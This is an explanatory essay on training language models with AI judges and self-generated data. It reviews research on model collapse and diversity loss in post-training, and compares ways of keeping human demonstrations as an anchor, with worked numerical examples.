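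In *SEIF* (2026), a model judges its own responses and filters out self-contradictory instructions. The researchers measured how well both kinds of judgment agreed with people's over three rounds, then had annotators compare the final models' responses without knowing which model wrote them. Annotators agreed reasonably well with the judge and preferred the trained model's responses. Few of the other methods include a comparison like this.

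### What human text still adds to the ranking

Methods that leave demonstrations out of the pairs still depend on human judgments. PairRM learned from human preferences. Yuan and colleagues' judge learned to score partly from OpenAssistant prompts with several human responses that people had ranked, and the researchers kept a scoring example only if its scores put the responses in the same order as the human ranking. Demonstrations that lose to the model can still be useful, because a ranked set of mediocre human answers can teach a judge what people value.

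A demonstration can also be a useful candidate. A judge can only choose among the texts it sees, and the model's samples tend to miss the same things. Suppose the model writes an excellent answer 1% of the time and the demonstrators do so 10% of the time. Five samples contain an excellent answer for about 5% of prompts. Adding one demonstration raises that to 14%, and a good judge would pick that answer. In translation, human references seem to have won about a fifth of the three-way contests, so discarding all of them would have lost good training text. After scores slipped in the last round, Wu and colleagues suggested that high-quality human annotations might help further rounds, but they didn't test this.

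The last use is to check the judge, which doesn't require people to read the whole dataset. Reversing pairs reduces the number of wrong labels exactly when fewer than half of the reversals are mistakes, regardless of the judge's accuracy or the model's quality. A developer can estimate the share of mistaken reversals from 100 randomly chosen reversed pairs. At the same rates as before, that costs $320, and the estimate is accurate to within about ten percentage points. For DNPO, this check would have shown how many reversals resembled the kickball paraphrase and how many resembled the museum visit.

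## Keeping weaker human text to prevent collapse and sameness

The main argument for keeping human demonstrations, even when a judge prefers the model's answers on most prompts, is that they can contain a fact the model never learned, an approach it hardly ever tries, or an opinion few people hold. A thousand samples from the model will contain little of this, however good each one is, because they all come from the same distribution. If a developer deletes the demonstrations and trains on the model's best samples instead, such content will become even rarer in the model's output.

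*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) points out that unlikely events often concern marginalized groups, so a model that has lost those events treats the groups less fairly.

### How rare answers vanish

When models train repeatedly on model output, they first lose rare content, and later generations bear little resemblance to the original data. Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. Sampling alone can cause it. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a die rolled ten times without landing on 2, which happens about 16% of the time. If the die is then reweighted to match those ten rolls, it can no longer land on 2.

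For a case closer to training data, suppose people answer a question in 31 ways. One common answer accounts for 70% of replies, and 30 unusual answers account for 1% each. A developer collects 100 replies from people and trains a model that gives each answer exactly as often as it appears among them. The developer then draws 100 replies from that model, trains a second model on them, and so on. Any one unusual answer is absent from the first hundred replies with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. No later model can write an answer that has dropped out, so the number of unusual answers can only fall:

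| Set of 100 replies | First (from people) | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual answers still present, on average | 19 | 14 | 8 | 5 |

The unusual answers together still make up 30% of replies on average, but by the tenth set about five of them make up the share that thirty did before. Eventually a single answer fills the whole set. Shumailov and colleagues show that an answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so an answer that 1% of people give has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

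Real models lose rare answers less abruptly, because they generalize from similar texts and never give an answer a probability of exactly zero. But common sampling settings speed up the loss. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that low temperatures and tight limits on the candidate tokens remove rare content. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. If the model in the example sampled whole replies this way, the probability of each unusual answer would fall from 1% to 0.02% in one round.

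### Training on a model's own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, then had it predict the 64 tokens after each 64-token block, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, had it generate another, and continued for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

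Fine-tuning on the real text cut the model's perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text from 115 to 34 (lower is better). Fine-tuning on generated text instead left perplexity 20 to 28 points higher. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with slightly muddled text about church architecture. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

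In a second version, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation, and perplexity rose only a little. They also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason for the small rise.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem because its models generated text by beam search, which keeps only the few most likely continuations. Each dataset was therefore likely to be less varied than ordinary samples even before the next model trained on it.

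### Keeping the original data in the mix

Developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two policies in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. The next model trained either on the new text alone or on the original stories plus all the text generated so far.

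The loss on unseen original stories rose from one generation to the next when models trained only on the new text, but stayed level or fell when they trained on all the text so far, including the original stories. Models trained on datasets that grew to the same size but contained only generated text still got worse, though more slowly, so the original stories did more than add volume.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model fits an output to $d$ inputs from $T$ noisy examples per round. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise. Earlier work had shown that if each round replaces the data, the error after $n$ rounds is

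$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n.$$

If the developer keeps everything, they prove that it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

The data from round $i$ make up a fraction $1/i$ of the dataset at that point, so their random errors reach the model at $1/i$ of their size, and squaring gives $1/i^2$. These are the errors as multiples of the first model's error:

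| Rounds | Replace the data | Generated data only, growing each round | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

In the image experiments, keeping all the data didn't preserve all the variety. Models trained on photographs of faces still produced the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but stopped producing details such as glasses.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, so the original text in the language experiment wasn't written by people. It prevented collapse because it came from outside the loop of models training on earlier models' output. Text from a stronger model could presumably also prevent collapse, though it wouldn't add knowledge that only people have.

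Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, asked how much original data a loop needs if the mixture stays constant. Let $\lambda$ be the amount of generated data for each unit of real data. They prove that a model which starts close to the best possible fit returns to it if

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac12.$$

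Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the real data and the best fit this kind of model can reach, and $L$ and $\alpha$ describe how the likelihood behaves near that fit. If the model can fit the data perfectly, $\varepsilon$ is zero and up to a third of the training set can be generated. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In tests on small images, one model stayed stable with equal amounts of real and generated data, while on faces it needed at least about twice as much real data. Training on generated images alone always failed. The same real images can be reused in every round, so the loop doesn't need fresh data.

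The researchers tested this only on images and toy data, but *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a statistical model of language. In that model, collapse is unavoidable when training on generated text alone, but it can eventually be avoided if the amount of generated text stays below a limit.

All of these studies treat the original data as the standard and measure error as distance from it. Bertrand and colleagues' loop is stable because it returns to the model that fits the real data best. If the real data are demonstrations weaker than the model, their quality again limits the model's. In the earlier example, the demonstrators' mean quality was 0.45 and the model's was 0.775. Suppose each round trains on 10% demonstrations and 90% unselected samples from the latest model. After ten rounds the model's mean quality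 is 0.56, and it keeps falling towards 0.45.

### Selecting which samples to keep

Developers who train on a model's own samples usually select them first. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what this selection does over many rounds of training. Its example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures per request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The pictures users pick have ended up in public datasets.

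In their model of the process, the current generator produces $K$ samples, and a person picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. The next generator trains only on the picks. When $K$ is large, each round gives

$$p_{t+1}(y)=p_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

After $t$ rounds of picking, the first model's probability for each answer has been multiplied by $e^{tr}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescaled. This is also the solution to reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta=1/t$ for moving away from the first model, so ten rounds give the same model as one run with $\beta=0.1$. As $t$ grows, the average reward rises and the variance of the reward goes to zero. In the limit, the model writes only the highest-reward answers that the first model could already write, in their original proportions.

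Small preferences grow in the same way. Suppose a model writes two styles of cover letter equally often, and 55% of readers prefer the first style. Each round multiplies the odds in its favour by 55/45. The first style makes up 88% of letters after ten rounds and 98% after twenty, although 45% of readers still prefer the second. With only two candidates per pick, the drift is about half as fast. Ferbach and colleagues saw a related effect in experiments on small images, where picking by a classifier's confidence amplified the classifier's biases.

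They also consider a loop that mixes a fixed share $w$ of reference data into every round:

$$p_{t+1} = w\,p_{\text{ref}} + (1-w)\,p_t^{\text{picked}}.$$

If the first model matches the reference, every later model has a higher expected $e^{r}$ than the reference and stays within a bounded distance of it. The proof guarantees only a small gain, but it shows that a loop with both selection and an anchor can settle at a higher score than the human text used as the anchor.

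### From pretraining to preference training

Yang and colleagues, who proposed DNPO, regard collapse as a danger of pretraining on self-generated data, and call using such data in post-training practical and manageable. But Shumailov and colleagues' language experiment found collapse during fine-tuning, so the stage of training can't be the whole explanation. How the training uses the model's own text probably matters more.

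SPIN always trains toward the same human demonstrations and uses the model's own samples only as rejected text, so an ideal round would restore a rare answer that the model had lost. The demonstrations therefore limit how good the model can become, but it is unlikely to collapse the way a model does when it is repeatedly trained to copy its own samples.

Self-rewarding training and SPPO take both the chosen and rejected responses from the model's samples, so they are closer to Ferbach and colleagues' loop without reference data, where no outside text limits the model's drift. The self-rewarding and SPPO experiments ran for only two or three rounds, and in the cover letter example, three rounds of picking would raise the first style from 50% to only about 65%. But a single DPO run with a small $\beta$ can, in theory, move a model as far as many rounds of picking.

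DNPO falls between the two. Its judge kept the dataset's response as the chosen one in roughly 70% of pairs, so a large share of the chosen text came from outside the model. The researchers didn't plan this as protection against collapse, and the share would shrink as the model improved.

Preference training also removes some rare answers on purpose. If a model gives a wrong date 1% of the time, training with a good judge should eliminate that error. A loss of variety is a problem only if variety falls among answers that aren't wrong. Collapse experiments that measure distance from the original data can't show whether it does.

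### How much variety post-training removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated the two in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose makers published the model at each stage of post-training. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers and used embedding vectors to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think models learned to reason from about 2.3 million responses written by two other models. The Instruct models started from the first Think model and trained on broader data from several sources, including OpenAI models. The RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning.

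| Models | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | – | 93% |

Think lost variety relative to the pretrained model, mostly through SFT on the answers of two models. Instruct, which trained on more varied sources, recovered about 40% of the variety that the first Think model had lost. This is the most direct evidence that broader training text can restore variety, but Instruct also differed from Think in other ways, such as training without reasoning traces, and the study didn't isolate the effect of human text.

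The pretrained model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, by a measure that counts near-copies as one. For the finished Think and Instruct models, the figure was about 2.6. An LLM judge still preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of the comparisons. The finished models also used more varied wording, so a reader who saw one story from each model would probably not notice the sameness.

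The share of the loss that came from removing errors depended on the task. On a test of following explicit format instructions, 83% of the loss remained when the researchers compared only correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, 38% remained, which suggests that most of the loss there came from post-training removing wrong programs.

Karouzos and colleagues cite other research that found similar narrowing. Kirk and others found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs more alike, both for one prompt and across prompts. A 2025 study by Jiang and others found that aligned models of many families and sizes produced very similar outputs. If models from different developers omit the same things, a developer can't recover the missing content by sampling from a competitor. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) lists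 political opinion, creative writing and code as areas where researchers have found such narrowing.

Changing the sampling settings afterwards doesn't help much. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) reports that raising the temperature adds more incoherence than novelty. Karouzos and colleagues also suppressed the Think models' reasoning before the answer, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks but hardly changed variety.

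### Ways to keep human text without calling it better

A developer can keep demonstrations in training without labelling them as the better half of a pair. One way is to let a judge rank the pairs and add an SFT term for the demonstrations, with a weight $\gamma$:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}}(\text{ranked pairs}) + \gamma\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{demonstrations}).$$

Another is to reserve a fixed share $w$ of every round's SFT data for demonstrations and fill the rest with selected samples, as in Ferbach and colleagues' mixture. A third is to train a reference model on the demonstrations and penalize the new model for leaving it, by maximizing

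$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

These anchors protect different things. Return to the demonstrators who give poor, fair and excellent answers, use the quality scores from that example as rewards, and suppose that the judge never errs, that the judge always finds an excellent answer among the samples in the fixed-share method, and that training reaches its optimum. (For the SFT term, the calculation uses the average reward in place of the preference loss.) The settings below give nearly the same mean quality:

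| Method | Poor | Fair | Excellent | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.45 |
| Fixed share of demonstrations, $w=0.16$ | 3% | 11% | 86% | 0.91 |
| SFT term, $\gamma=0.1$ | 2% | 14% | 84% | 0.91 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.14$ | 0.1% | 16% | 83% | 0.92 |

With the KL penalty, the poor answer almost vanishes. The penalty is large when the model writes something the reference wouldn't, but small when it stops writing something the reference would. A model that gave only the excellent answer would have a divergence of $\ln 10\approx 2.3$, however many other answers people give. The SFT loss becomes infinite if the model drops any answer that people give, so here the model keeps the poor answer at about a tenth of its original share. Karouzos and colleagues cite studies that trace collapse to the KL penalty, and one that proposes optimizing the divergence in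 the other direction, as SFT does.

"Poor" in this table means only that the judge gives the answer a low score. Such an answer could contain a wrong date or be a good reply in an unusual dialect. An SFT term preserves both kinds, so a developer who wants to keep only the second has to remove factual errors and empty replies from the demonstrations first.

If a fixed share of the training data is human text, the judge shouldn't choose which human text to keep. In *MONAL*, Yang, Ali and colleagues (2024) had language models score model and human answers from 1 to 5. ChatGPT gave its own answers an average of 4.33 and the human ones 2.48, while GPT-4 gave 4.56 and 2.77. The human answers may have been worse, but either way, judges like these would discard most human text, along with any variety it added.

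A developer could also keep human text on the chosen side for its style or variety alone. Let $s$ be a judge's quality score, $D$ a text's average distance from the model's other samples, $y$ the demonstration and $y'$ the model's sample. The demonstration would then be chosen only if

$$|s(y)-s(y')|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad D(y)>D(y'),$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference in quality that the developer will overlook. This rule would leave out the blouse refusal if the judge scored the review much higher, but keep a sound answer that takes an approach the model rarely uses. Its weakness is that typos and odd formatting also make a text distant from the model's samples. If the model learned to reward those marks, it would imitate how people write without gaining anything they know. Karouzos and colleagues list several proposals for making preference training favour diversity directly,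 which wouldn't require human text at all.

### How strong the anchor should be

Anchoring a model to weaker text can pull it back towards the ceiling that filtering and reversing were meant to remove, but the developer can limit this effect by setting the anchor's weight. In the example with a fixed share $w$ of demonstrations, the mean quality is $1-0.55w$, so a model that started at 0.775 still improves as long as demonstrations make up less than about 41% of the data. A share of 10% gives a mean quality of 0.945.

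This reply works only if something, such as selection by a judge or reward model, pushes the model's quality back up. In the loop without selection, a 10% share of human text pulled the model down towards 0.45, and a 1% share would do the same, only more slowly. The better the judge or reward model is, the less quality the model loses by keeping human text as an anchor. A judge no better than chance would leave the original ceiling in place.

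The weight can vary by prompt. Karouzos and colleagues measured a 78% loss of variety in the Think models on PRISM, a dataset that includes contested questions about values, where a single answer can't represent the range of views. An anchor seems most useful for such questions and for creative writing. Maths problems have one right answer, so a developer may reasonably accept 16 solutions that look nearly the same.

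A small share of human text can keep rare answers from disappearing. In the example with 30 unusual answers, suppose 10 of every 100 replies come from people and 90 from the latest model. The number of unusual answers then levels off at about 10 instead of falling to zero, because new human replies keep reintroducing lost ones. If half the replies come from people, it levels off at about 17, close to the 19 in a set written entirely by people. This works only if people write new replies or the developer draws them from a large enough stock, because repeating the same ten replies can bring back only the answers they contain.

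The experiments so far provide little evidence about anchoring a model to demonstrations known to be weaker than its own output. The collapse studies used Wikipedia text, model-written stories, molecules and images, and no model in them had surpassed its data. Xu and colleagues' translation experiment came closer, but they applied its SFT term mostly to model-written translations. SPACE used text from a stronger model. None of these experiments kept human answers that people had judged worse than the model's, varied their weight, and measured the effect on both quality and variety.
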